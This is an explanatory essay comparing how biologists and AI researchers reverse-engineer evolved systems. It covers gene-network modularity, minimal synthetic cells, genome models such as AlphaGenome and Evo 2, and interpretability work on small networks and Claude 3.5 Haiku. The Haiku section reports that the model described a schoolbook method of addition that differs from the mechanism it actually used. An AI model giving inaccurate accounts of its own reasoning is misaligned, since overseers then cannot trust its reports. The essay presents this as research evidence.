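XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A circuit that computes the two XORs separately can adapt to the new goal by changing only the few gates that combine them, while a circuit that mixes everything together may need changes throughout. The circuits that evolved under the fixed goal were non-modular, whereas those that evolved under the changing goals had modules that matched the smaller tasks and reached a given level of performance much faster.

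Changing goals can produce modularity only if the goals share a structure, since random new goals leave nothing to reuse, and even then modularity isn't guaranteed. In the simulations in *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, goals alternated as hosts and parasites evolved against each other. Modularity didn't increase at any setting, even when only half of the relevant genes were involved in the host-parasite interaction.

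The way mutations work may also contribute to modularity. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* compares mutations that add a random amount to the strength of a connection with mutations that multiply it by a random factor, which it describes as more realistic. A 10% change to a connection of strength 0.001 moves it by only 0.0001, so weak connections tend to stay weak. When the population evolves toward modular goals, it loses most of the connections between modules.

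### A circuit that ignores brief signals

Besides modules, regulatory networks contain small patterns, called *network motifs*, that recur more often than they would by chance. In 2002 Alon's group counted about 40 examples of one motif, the feed-forward loop, in the known network of *E. coli*. Randomly rewired networks in which each gene kept the same number of connections had about seven.

In a feed-forward loop, gene X switches on gene Y, and both X and Y control gene Z. In a common version, Z needs both. When a signal activates X, the cell starts making Y's protein, but Z stays off until there is enough of it. If the protein's final level is M and the cell loses it at rate α, its level after time t is

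Y(t) = M(1 − e^(−αt)).

If Z needs a level of at least K, it switches on after

T = (1/α) ln[M/(M − K)].

Suppose growth dilutes the protein by half every 60 minutes and Z needs 20% of the final level. Then T is about 19 minutes, and a signal that lasts 12 minutes has no effect on Z. The loop therefore filters out brief signals. When a longer signal ends, X becomes inactive and Z switches off without this delay.

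Someone who understands this can also predict that two short signals close together can switch on Z even if neither would alone. After a 12-minute signal, Y has reached about 13% of its final level. If a second signal arrives five minutes after the first ends, Y starts from about 12% and needs only another eight minutes to reach the threshold.

Shmoolik Mangan, Alon Zaslaver and Uri Alon tested the delay in living bacteria in 2003. *E. coli* uses a loop of this kind to control the genes that break down arabinose, a sugar. X is *crp*, which responds to cAMP, a molecule that builds up when glucose is scarce, and Y is *araC*, whose protein detects arabinose. The researchers used a fluorescent protein to track the activity of the arabinose genes and compared it with that of the genes for digesting lactose, which *crp* controls without such a loop. After they added cAMP, the arabinose genes responded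 about 20 minutes later than the lactose genes. There was no comparable delay when the signal stopped, which confirmed the asymmetry that makes the loop a filter.

Lazebnik hoped for this kind of result when he asked biologists to adopt an engineer's language. A standard part with a known behaviour can help them understand an unfamiliar network. But the loop's shape alone doesn't determine its behaviour. If either X or Y is enough to switch on Z, the loop responds at once and delays switching off instead. Biologists have found such a loop among the genes for the bacterium's flagella, the filaments it swims with.

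Linux packages contain many feed-forward loops. For example, package A may require B and C when B already requires C. A's direct requirement for C makes no difference to what the computer installs. Pang and Maslov removed these redundant requirements from their map, which reduced the average number of direct requirements per package from about 4.7 to 2.4.

### A chip that used its own physics

The best-known evidence for the opposite view comes from a 1996 experiment by Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex. He used a chip whose user can set each cell's function and connections by loading a string of bits. He restricted the circuit to a corner of ten by ten cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure. The circuit had to produce one output for a 1 kilohertz tone and another for a 10 kilohertz tone.

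An engineer would normally use a clock. With one that ticks a million times a second, a circuit can count about 50 ticks during each high phase of the faster tone and 500 during the slower one. Thompson provided no clock, and the cells respond within nanoseconds, thousands of times too fast for the task. He started with 50 random strings, loaded each into the real chip, scored it, and bred the next generation from the better ones. Within about 5,000 generations the chip distinguished the tones perfectly.

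Thompson then fixed one cell after another at a constant value and found that about a third of them mattered. Some of those had no chain of connections through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well without them. They presumably influenced their neighbours through the chip's power supply or through electromagnetic effects that designers try to eliminate. The same 1,800 bits also worked less well in another corner of the chip, and the circuit was reliable only within a temperature range of about ten degrees.

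A circuit diagram would therefore have left out part of the mechanism, much as the worm's connectome leaves out the chemicals that drift between neurons. The case also shows a limit of measuring complexity by file size. The string is only 225 bytes long, but it worked partly because of the physics of one corner of one chip, which nobody had written down.

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell analysed the circuit extensively and published their results in 1999. They identified the feedback loops it relied on and found that its output settled almost immediately after each high phase of the tone ended. Even with their expertise, the complete configuration, the physical chip and the freedom to alter any of the circuit's hundred cells, they could not fully establish how it measured the length of that phase, which was the step its operation depended on.

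Natural selection does not necessarily produce circuits like this one. Thompson evolved this one on a single chip under nearly constant conditions, so a trick that worked only there had no disadvantage. When he later used several chips at different temperatures, the resulting circuits no longer depended on the peculiarities of one chip. Bacteria also have to cope with changing temperatures and random variation in the number of each molecule they contain, so selection should remove many of the most delicate tricks.

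### Tangles and parts

Anselm Levskaya took the pessimistic view in *Comparing E. coli to Linux*, an online discussion started by McCorkle (2010). "Biology did not evolve to be understood", he wrote. "It evolved to work." He expected any tidy levels found in a cell to be "leaky", meaning that details of lower levels keep affecting higher ones. He also objected to calling a genome an operating system, and said that physics acting on thousands of kinds of protein is closer to one. Russ, less emphatically, called biology messier than software, since "No one refactors biological systems" (refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does).

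Alon argues the opposite, that evolution under changing demands favours separable parts. John Wentworth's forum post *Evolution of Modularity*, which summarises a chapter of Alon's textbook, points out that biologists can attach part of one protein to another and the part still works, or make a fly grow legs in place of its antennae by altering particular genes. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012) reviews evidence of modules at scales from proteins to ecosystems.

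This evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that evolution produces *only* tangles, but the explanation for it is less secure. Wentworth admits that he has seen no quantitative evidence that natural environments change in the way the simulations require. His main support is that the theory seems to predict where modules are missing, though the examples were picked after the fact. An animal's food can change without any change in how it breathes, and it has separate organs for eating and breathing. The demands on a ribosome hardly vary, and most of its pieces have no obvious separate function.

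Levskaya and Alon disagree less than they seem to. A module only has to be approximately independent to be useful for rough predictions. A biologist can use the feed-forward loop to predict when a group of genes will switch on without knowing how AraC binds DNA. Redesigning AraC would require that knowledge, and the protein might not divide into convenient modules. Designed systems have the same problem in a milder form. The chip that runs Linux also relies on physics, but its engineers worked hard to stop that physics from affecting the program.

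Evolved systems are probably harder to understand on average than designed ones, but how much harder depends heavily on the conditions they evolved in and on how much detail the investigator needs. *E. coli* may also be an unusually favourable example. Zimmer notes that a typical human gene has many switches, and that thousands of other human genes make RNA that encodes no protein but may switch genes on and off. He suggests that a complete map of the human network might be more top-heavy than the bacterium's, with overlapping modules more like those of Linux. The human network would then have the kind of shared parts that make Linux fragile, but no programmers would have documented what those parts were for.

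## What experiments on genomes have explained and what they have only reproduced

Genomes come without such documentation, so biologists mostly find out what a part of a genome does by changing it and observing the effect on the cell. They have made the most progress with mycoplasmas, bacteria that lack a cell wall and have some of the smallest genomes of any organism that grows by itself. In 2010 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a complete mycoplasma genome from chemicals. By 2016 the team had cut it down to little more than a cell needs to grow in the laboratory. The reduced genome takes up about as much disk space as a small photograph, but biologists still don't know what some of it does.

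### A copy and a failed design

The 2010 cell, JCVI-syn1.0, carried a synthetic genome of 901 genes, essentially copied from *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that infects goats. The team had to check the genome letter by letter because a single missing letter in an essential gene had kept an earlier version from working. They could correct the error without knowing what most of the other 900 genes did.

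The team then used existing knowledge about genes to design the smallest genome that should support a cell. According to *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering*, the design did not produce a living cell. This failure is better evidence of how well genomes are understood than the successful copy is, because the design required predicting which genes a cell can lose.

So the team turned to trial and error. They inserted a short piece of DNA at random places in the genomes of many cells. An insertion usually breaks the gene it lands in, so if cells keep growing with a particular gene broken, they can do without that gene. After four rounds, the team had sorted all 901 genes.

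| Effect of breaking the gene | Genes |
|---|---|
| No surviving cell had a broken copy | 240 |
| Severe loss of growth | 48 |
| Some loss of growth | 126 |
| Very little loss of growth | 55 |
| No noticeable effect | 432 |

Deleting all 432 genes in the last row at once could still kill the cell, because two genes may do the same job. *Bacterial genome reductions* reports that biologists shrinking the *E. coli* genome in 2002 found pairs of genes where the cell survived the loss of either one but not both. The 432 genes form 93,096 pairs, far too many to test one by one. The team that built JCVI-syn3.0 instead reduced the genome one eighth at a time and then combined the reduced pieces. An intermediate version had 516 genes, and the final one had 473.

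JCVI-syn3.0 takes about three hours to double, compared with one hour for syn1.0, and tends to grow into long filaments. JCVI-syn3A, a later version with 19 of the lost genes restored, has a more regular shape and doubles in about two hours. *Data Incompleteness May form a Hard-to-Overcome Barrier to Decoding Life's Mechanism* gives the length of its genome as 543,000 letters, which is about 136 kilobytes at two bits per letter.

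### Genes that a cell needs for unknown reasons

*Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* reports that when the team published syn3.0, they could not give a specific function for 149 of its genes. For 79 of those, they could not even name a broad category of function. Like the biologists with Lazebnik's radio, they had learned which parts the system needs but not what all of them do.

Some of the later progress came from asking what a cell must be able to do and then looking for a gene that might do it. Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, called this looking for functions as an engineer would. For example, the chemistry in any cell occasionally goes wrong, so the cell should have some way to neutralize the toxic by-products and remove damaged proteins. Biologists have since matched several dozen of the unexplained genes to such functions.

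Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, started from the 56 proteins that still had no informative description. They compared the proteins' sequences and predicted shapes with those of known proteins and found informative similarities for 16. That leaves 40 without an informative description, or about 9% of the 438 proteins that syn3.0 makes. The fairer comparison for these 40 is with the genes that had no known role at all in 2016, which number 65 or 79 depending on who counts. Comparing them with the original 149 would be misleading, because that figure included genes whose general function biologists already knew.

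The 16 similarities are leads for experiments. One of the proteins resembles known sugar carriers. It may bring in certain sugars that the cell has enzymes to use but for which biologists had not found a carrier. It may also carry the building blocks of DNA and RNA, which have no known carrier either. Several other proteins resemble enzymes but lack the parts they would need to work as enzymes, yet breaking their genes harms the cell. Software predicts with high confidence that half of another protein folds into a shape like a cupped palm, but nothing in the databases has a similar shape, and the protein's job is unknown.

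A sensible explanation of why one gene matters failed when it was tested. Many bacteria have pairs of genes in which one makes a toxin and the other makes an antitoxin that controls it. Breaking one such antitoxin gene in syn1.0 harmed the cell, presumably because it released the toxin. Both syn3.0 and syn3A lack the toxin, so breaking the antitoxin gene in them should do no harm, but syn3A cells with the broken gene still grew less well. Mushegian and colleagues suspect that the antitoxin has a second job. However, the insertion used to break a gene can also disturb neighbouring genes, and earlier experiments found signs of this close to the antitoxin gene. If that is the cause, the experiment measured the importance of a different gene.

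### Simulating a cell from what biologists already know

In 2012 Jonathan Karr and colleagues published the first computer model of a whole cell. They chose *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which has 525 genes, and put in almost everything by hand. *Multi-scale models of whole cells* counts 1,900 parameters from over 900 publications and nearly 3,000 pages of code. The model divides the cell's activity into 28 processes, such as copying DNA and making proteins, and runs roughly as follows:

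1. Each process calculates what it would do in the next second, using whatever mathematics suits it best.
2. The model uses the results to update 16 shared sets of variables, such as the number of each kind of protein.
3. The processes read the new values and calculate the next second.

According to *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype*, a simulated cell took about 10 hours of computing, or around 36,000 rounds, to divide. A real cell takes about as long.

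For metabolism, the model uses a method called flux balance analysis. Let v be a list of the rates of all the cell's chemical reactions, and let S be a table of how much of each substance each reaction makes or uses up. The method looks for the rates that

maximise growth, subject to Sv = 0 and an upper and lower limit on each rate.

In flux balance analysis, the condition Sv = 0 means that the cell uses each substance as fast as it makes it. The limit on a reaction's rate might depend on how many copies of an enzyme the cell has at that moment. The method works well for many bacteria, but the modeller assumes that the cell maximises growth, so a simulated cell that grows efficiently is not evidence that real cells do.

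Karr's team simulated 128 normal cells, and according to *Construction of Multiscale Genome-Scale Metabolic Models*, the results agreed with experiments on doubling time, chemical composition and gene activity. Some of that agreement probably comes from how the model's 1,900 parameters were chosen, because anyone choosing them will prefer values that give a cell of about the right size and growth rate. Removing genes is a better test. Karr and colleagues disabled each gene in turn and reported that the model correctly predicted whether the bacterium needs the gene in 79% of cases. Experiments had classed 382 of the 525 genes as essential, so calling every gene essential would have been right for at least 73% of them.

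Unlike the simulated 6502 chip, which ran perfectly without any information about adders, this model could include a gene only after the modellers stated what it does. Disabling a gene of unknown function therefore changes nothing in the simulation. The model can still show whether thousands of separate findings are consistent, and if it clearly disagrees with a real cell, biologists know where to look for a mistake. *Genome-driven cell engineering review* describes how others have since used the model to search for smaller genomes by deleting genes in simulation.

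From 2022, researchers built models of the minimal cell that also track where its molecules are. In the average of 50 runs of one of these, the 4D whole-cell model, the simulated syn3A cell finished copying its chromosome after 50 minutes and divided after 105, close to the two hours that a real cell takes. A good match like this is more or less impressive depending on what the modellers assumed. In *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes*, a 2026 study that builds on this model, copying starts at five minutes by assumption. Two copying machines then move in opposite directions at 100 letters per second, a speed based on measurements in a related species. The time they need is

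543,000 / (2 × 100) = 2,715 seconds, or about 45 minutes.

Because the timing in that study was fixed, the chromosome was bound to be finished at about 50 minutes. The study was about what happens afterwards, as the two copies move apart, and the fixed timing doesn't weaken those conclusions.

A more serious objection is that earlier models reproduced the shape of the chromosome, which spreads through the whole of a real syn3A cell, without explaining it. *Abundant positively-charged proteins underlie JCVI-Syn3A's expanded nucleoid and ribosome distribution* (2026) points out that the modellers had placed the ribosomes where experiments had found them and then fitted the DNA into the remaining space, so the chromosome had to spread out. The paper proposes instead that the chromosome spreads because an unusually large share of syn3A's proteins carry a positive charge. DNA is negatively charged,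 so changing the charge of the proteins should change how far the chromosome spreads. The earlier models could not have predicted this because they left out both charge and most of the proteins.

Other models have become more detailed without predicting more. *Compartment-guided assembly of large-scale molecular models with Bentopy* (2026) presents a model of a cell half the normal diameter, with 7,193 proteins and 34,693 smaller molecules. The modellers took these amounts from measurements, so the model is a careful inventory from which others can start simulations.

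### What biologists have instead of a byte comparison

Volunteers who decompile games can check their work by comparing bytes, because matching bytes guarantee the right behaviour. The same comparison between two genomes shows only whether one is a copy of the other. A redesigned genome is meant to differ from the original, so biologists have to put it into a cell and see whether the cell grows.

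Checking whether a cell grows is a slow and imprecise way to test a genome design. Syn3.0 takes three hours to double, and a design that fails leaves no cell to examine. Volunteers can replace one function of a game without changing the rest, but changing one gene can affect its neighbours, or have no effect until a second gene is also missing.

The result also depends on where the cell grows. The team tested syn3.0 in a nutrient-rich broth with no parasites or rival bacteria. About 12% of the proteins in natural *M. mycoides* carry a signal for export from the cell, compared with 3% in syn3.0. Mushegian and colleagues suggest that many of the lost proteins helped the bacterium deal with its host, a role that the team could not detect by growing cells in broth. Similarly, a rebuilt program may fail on inputs that nobody tested.

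Mass mutation assays partly make up for this by testing thousands of changes at once. In 2018 Gregory Findlay and colleagues measured the effects of 3,893 single-letter changes in *BRCA1*, a gene in which some mutations greatly raise the risk of breast cancer. They made each change in the gene's normal place in human cells that need *BRCA1* to survive. These were under 2% of the single-letter changes possible in the whole gene, and most were in parts biologists already knew to be important.

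Reporter assays can cover far more DNA. They measure how strongly a short stretch of DNA switches on a test gene, but because the stretch has been taken out of the genome, they miss any influence from distant parts of the chromosome. Biologists also compare people who naturally differ at one DNA letter, to see whether those with a particular letter make more or less of some gene's product. But neighbouring letters tend to be inherited together, so it is often hard to tell which one is responsible. None of these methods is exact, but together they provide enough known answers to score a computer's predictions.

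### Predicting the effect of a mutation

*Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind model that takes a stretch of about a million letters of DNA and predicts what laboratory measurements of it would show. For human DNA, it produces 5,930 sets of predictions, called tracks. One track might predict how much RNA liver cells copy from each position, and another how accessible the DNA is to proteins in some type of blood cell. To predict the effect of a mutation, a user runs the model on the original and altered sequences and compares the results.

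AlphaGenome equalled or beat the best earlier model in 25 of 26 tests of this kind, but users can't judge from that ranking how far to trust it. The table gives correlations between predicted and measured effects, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The last column compares only the sizes of the effects, ignoring whether each was an increase or a decrease.

| Effect of a mutation on | Correlation | Correlation of sizes only |
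|---|---|---|
| Amount of RNA from a gene | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Accessibility of the DNA | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Attachment of a protein called SPI1 | 0.55 | 0.12 |

AlphaGenome is evidently much better at predicting the direction of a mutation's effect than its size. Measurement error also lowers these figures, so even a perfect model would score below 1. If users keep only the predictions confident enough to get the direction right 90% of the time, AlphaGenome covers 41% of the mutations known to affect a gene's activity, compared with 19% for Borzoi, the previous best model.

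Avsec and colleagues say that AlphaGenome still has difficulty with switches more than 100,000 letters from their gene, and with differences between tissues. They have not tested it on the complete genomes of individual people, a known weak point for such models. As *Evolving computational paradigms for noncoding variant pathogenicity prediction* explains, AlphaGenome predicts effects on molecules, not whether a person will become ill.

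Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California, learned from DNA alone. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, trained it to predict the next letter in 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from all kinds of organisms. Nobody labelled the genes or told the model which mutations cause disease. Its score for a mutation is

log P(altered sequence) − log P(original sequence),

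where P is the probability that the model assigns to a sequence. A very negative score means that the altered sequence looks unlike what evolution has tended to keep. The scores drop sharply, for instance, for mutations in the three letters that mark the start of a gene.

A common measure of such scores is how often they rate a randomly chosen harmful mutation as worse than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would achieve 0.5. Brixi and colleagues trained a classifier on Evo 2's internal activity and some of the *BRCA1* results, and it reached 0.95 on the rest. Without such training, Evo 2 was the best of the models they compared on mutations outside the protein-coding parts of genes. On single-letter changes within those parts, three other models beat it, including AlphaMissense, which specialises in proteins. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of a gene involved in a blood-vessel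 disease, reports scores of 0.71 for the smaller version of Evo 2 and 0.94 for AlphaMissense. That comparison used only 39 mutations, 11 of them harmless, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Evo 2's most informative failure was on proteins from human viruses, where its scores for mutations did not correlate with their measured effects. For safety, the team had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. General knowledge of how proteins work should have carried over at least a little, so the model seems to depend heavily on having seen related sequences.

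### Is a good prediction an explanation?

*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (revised version, March 2026) says in its abstract that biologists still lack the understanding to predict the effects of many classes of changes to a genome. Understanding a genome also takes more than making correct predictions about it. A biologist with access to AlphaGenome can already correctly predict a good deal about the genome, but has to run the model again for every new question, much like someone with a perfect simulation of the 6502 chip.

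About 9.3 billion single-letter changes to the human genome are possible. AlphaGenome takes just under a second to score each one on one fast processor, so scoring them all would take up to 295 years, or about four months on a thousand processors. There are 4.5 trillion ways to make two changes at once within a single stretch of a million letters, and scoring those would take one processor about 140,000 years.

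AlphaGenome also gives no estimate of the uncertainty in its predictions, which Avsec and colleagues list as something to add. A prediction alone doesn't show when it is likely to fail, whereas someone who knows a mechanism has at least some idea of when it will stop applying. For example, a biologist who knows how the feed-forward loop in *E. coli* works can tell when its delay will be shorter.

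AlphaGenome can still help researchers find a mechanism. In some patients with leukaemia, two extra letters of DNA switch on the cancer-causing gene *TAL1* from 7,500 letters away. The model correctly predicted the increase in the gene's activity. Avsec and colleagues then changed each nearby letter in the model's input, one at a time, to see which ones affected the prediction. None did in the normal sequence, but in the mutated sequence the letters that mattered formed a site where the protein MYB attaches.

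That is an explanation, because it implies that destroying the new site should undo the effect, and that a different insertion in the same place should do nothing unless it also creates such a site. Biologists discovered this mechanism in 2014, so here the method recovered a known answer. The analysis also found a second site nearby that matters only in the mutated sequence. Nobody knows what that site does, and finding out would be a better test of the method.

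### Looking for biological concepts inside Evo 2

Another approach is to examine what the model has learned. Brixi and colleagues, working with the AI company Goodfire, trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe Evo 2's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list. They searched for features that become active in particular kinds of DNA. Some matched the boundaries of protein-coding stretches, including in the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data. One feature, number 19,746, matched prophages, which are viral genomes lodged inside bacterial ones.

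*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the prophage feature on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 known prophages. The feature picked out the prophages cleanly in some genomes but was noisy or active in the wrong places in others. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.64. A classifier trained on Evo 2's internal activity scored 0.68, and the best conventional program, which doesn't use Evo 2, scored about 0.79. All of these scores may be slightly too low, because the study also found 22 likely prophages that nobody had recorded. Even so, "prophage" is only an approximate name for what feature 19,746 responds to.

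The search also started from concepts that biologists already had, so it can show that Evo 2 has learned something like a known concept but can't easily reveal a new one. Goodfire also points out that people can't read DNA. A researcher who finds a feature in a language model can often guess what the sentences that activate it have in common by reading them, but with a genome model the researcher sees only strings of A, C, G and T.

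*Interpretable variant effect prediction* describes an attempt to explain in words Evo 2's predictions for 4.2 million recorded human mutations. Small programs estimate which biological features each mutation disrupts, and a language model writes an explanation from those estimates. A doctor would find this much more useful than a score alone. But any errors in the estimates carry over into the explanation, and the fluent text makes them harder to notice. Biologists can at least check specific claims in a cell, such as that a mutation destroys the site where a certain protein attaches.

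### Genomes that a model wrote

Evo 2 and its predecessor can also write new DNA. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, first reported in 2025 and published in 2026) reports the first working complete genomes designed by such models. The team used as its template ΦX174, a bacteriophage (a virus that infects bacteria) with 11 genes and a genome that would fit in about 1.3 kilobytes.

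Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a review of the model's first year, reports that 16 of the 285 phage designs the team tested (5.6%) could multiply and inhibit the growth of their target bacteria without affecting unrelated strains. The working phages differed from ΦX174. In one of them, the protein that packs DNA into the virus's shell came from a distant relative, and microscope images confirmed that the virus used it.

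It is harder to tell how much the models contributed to this success. A review on the site PREreview praises the laboratory work but objects that the preprint included no explicit baselines. The models would have added little if simply mixing parts of natural relatives of ΦX174 also produced a working phage about once in eighteen tries, but a lot if that almost never worked.

The 16 phages are successful rebuilds, but the researchers didn't need to know why these worked and the other 269 designs failed. Biologists also relied on testing to produce a living minimal cell, after the design based on their knowledge of genes failed. Comparing the results of all 285 phage designs might still show which combinations of genes are compatible.

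Designs for single switches in human DNA succeeded more often, though most still failed. Arc's researchers tried to write DNA that would be accessible in one type of human cell but not in another, and 4 of 24 designs showed more than a twofold difference in accessibility. Earlier designs arranged accessible stretches to spell short messages in Morse code. When collaborators put these into mouse cells, the measured pattern closely matched the intended one. Evo 2 produced these designs with help from AlphaGenome's predecessors, which the team used to choose among its suggestions.

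For larger genomes, researchers have so far relied mostly on software to judge the results. In *Transformer model generated bacteriophage genomes are compositionally distinct from natural sequences*, Ratcliff (2024) examined 1,002 phage genomes generated by an earlier model. A standard program classified 58% as viral, but a simple network could tell 93% of them from natural genomes by their overall composition.

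Evo 2's output looks more natural. It has generated 250 versions of the human mitochondrial genome, the small genome carried by the structures that supply a cell with energy, and ten sequences about as long as the genome of *M. genitalium*. Brixi and colleagues found that the mitochondrial sequences could have the right number of each kind of gene, and that many of their proteins should fold properly. *From prompts to genomes* (2026) warns against treating a fluent sequence as a workable genome, because a living cell also has to copy its DNA, pass it on and switch genes on at the right times. In a genome as long as *M. genitalium*'s, hundreds of genes must work together to do this, and a one-letter error was enough to keep the synthetic genome of 2010 from working.

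## Reverse-engineering trained neural networks

Evo 2 can write a whole genome, but the model is a file of numbers that nobody can read. Like other neural networks, it works through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The network takes in numbers that represent a text, an image or a stretch of DNA. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple rule such as replacing negative totals with zero, and passes the new numbers to the next layer. A training program, which can be short, sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the network's mistakes. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that developers design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge.

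Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to explain how a trained network works by identifying the computations its internal parts perform. They have explained a few tiny networks almost completely and some behaviours of large ones. They disagree about whether anyone will ever explain a large network as a whole.

### A binary without source code

The essay *Reading Made-Up Minds* compares a file of weights to a compiled program and describes learning as "a compiler whose source is data". Both the weights and the program look like meaningless numbers, and both run without anyone understanding them.

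A trained network, like a genome, never had any source code, so an explanation of how it works can't be checked against the source, as it could be for an operating system. The network's training data might contain thousands of correct sums but not a method for adding, and two networks that learn from the same data usually end up with different weights. Researchers also haven't agreed on what they are looking for. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that they share no formal definition of a mechanistic description, and Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, say there is no precise notion of a valid interpretation.

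Researchers have much better access to a network than biologists have to a cell. They can read every internal value, copy the network exactly, run it twice on the same input and change a single number between the runs. This access makes an explanation easy to test but doesn't supply one. Jonas and Kording had the same access to their simulated chip and still couldn't explain it with the standard methods of neuroscience.

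### More features than neurons

The obvious way to start is to find out what each neuron responds to, but most neurons respond to several unrelated things. A likely reason is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across many of them. Suppose two neurons have to represent three topics:

| Topic of the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
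|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 1 | 0 |
| Banking | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Cats | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can test for a topic by multiplying the two neurons' activity by the numbers in the topic's row and adding the results. If the text is only about banking, the scores are −0.5 for fruit, 1 for banking and −0.5 for cats, so the layer gets the right answer if it ignores negative scores. If the text is about both fruit and banking, the neurons hold 0.5 and 0.87, and both topics score 0.5 instead of 1. If it is about all three, their contributions cancel, leaving both neurons at zero, and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once. Neither neuron represents a single topic, and someone who studied neuron 1 alone would find that it responds to all three.

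Researchers don't know the rows of this table in advance, so they look for them with a sparse autoencoder, as Brixi and colleagues did with Evo 2. The autoencoder describes the activity x of the original network as a sum of directions dᵢ from a long list, or dictionary, each with a strength fᵢ that is zero or positive:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

Training looks for the directions and strengths that minimise

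‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term measures the error in the description. The second adds a penalty for each active feature, so the autoencoder learns to use only a few. With the three rows above as its dictionary, it can describe the banking text exactly with a penalty of λ, and the text about fruit and banking with a penalty of 2λ.

If the dictionary has room for a fourth entry, (0.5, 0.87), the autoencoder can describe fruit and banking together as one feature, which reduces the penalty to λ. When the two topics often occur together, training will favour the merged entry, even if the original network handles them separately. A dictionary therefore depends on both the network's representations and the penalty. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists related problems, including features that split, absorb each other or change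 when the autoencoder starts from different random numbers.

### Adding numbers on a circle

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues published one of the most complete explanations of a trained network. They trained a small network to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For 100 + 50, the answer is 37. They trained it on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs, but only much later began to answer the rest correctly.

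By examining the weights and activity, they found that it had learned to add by rotating around a circle:

1. It turns each number a into the angle 2πka/113 and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. The setting k determines how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle, and the network uses five settings: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It combines the two inputs with the identities cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v and sin(u + v) = sin u cos v + cos u sin v. This gives the position of a + b on the circle. A total above 112 needs no special treatment, because going all the way round leads back to the same place.
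3. It scores every possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 only for the correct remainder.
4. It adds up the scores for the five settings and picks the highest.

The network needs several settings of k because a single setting can't separate the answers well. For 100 + 50, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998 when k is 14, almost the same as the correct answer, 37. When k is 35, 45 scores −0.99. If all five settings count equally, 37 gets a total of 5 and 45 gets about 1.4.

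Nanda's team tested the explanation by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting the parts that use the five settings ruined its performance, while deleting everything else slightly improved it. The team also saw the circular method forming inside the network while its answers to new pairs were still poor, which nobody could have learned from the answers alone.

This was an unusually easy case because the researchers knew the exact rule for the task. The network has more than 200,000 weights, and an ordinary program does the same job in one line. According to IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, a program called MIPS can automate such work on small networks: it extracts the learned algorithm and writes it in Python. A language model has billions of weights, and nobody has a one-line program for most of what it does.

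### Tracing a single answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers used sparse features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that the company was then selling. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, report the results. For each prompt, they proceeded roughly as follows:

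1. They took a replacement model, trained in advance, in which 30 million features stand in for the original neurons. They kept the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, and added error terms to cover any difference between the two models.
2. They traced which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the answer, and removed the unimportant ones from the resulting graph.
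3. They went back to the original model, suppressed or replaced some of the features, and checked whether its answer changed as the graph implied.

When researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to "Sacramento".

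For 36 + 59, Haiku used two paths at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other looked up the last digits, 6 and 9, in a memorised table and found that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Haiku described the method that schools teach, in which 6 + 9 makes 15, the 1 carries over, and 3 + 5 + 1 makes 9. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add separately. A model's account of its own reasoning is therefore weak evidence about its mechanism.

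The same "6 plus 9" feature also became active in text with no explicit arithmetic. In one case, the model was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit. This is especially good evidence for the explanation because the replacement worked in a setting far from the one where the researchers first found the feature.

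Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from those successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The way the researchers set up the interventions guarantees some of the agreement between the interventions and the graphs, so they rely most on changes in the model's final answer as evidence. Each graph covers only one prompt. A user who understands how Haiku adds 36 and 59 can make a good guess about how it adds 46 and 79, but can't tell from the graph how it will respond to a request for medical advice.

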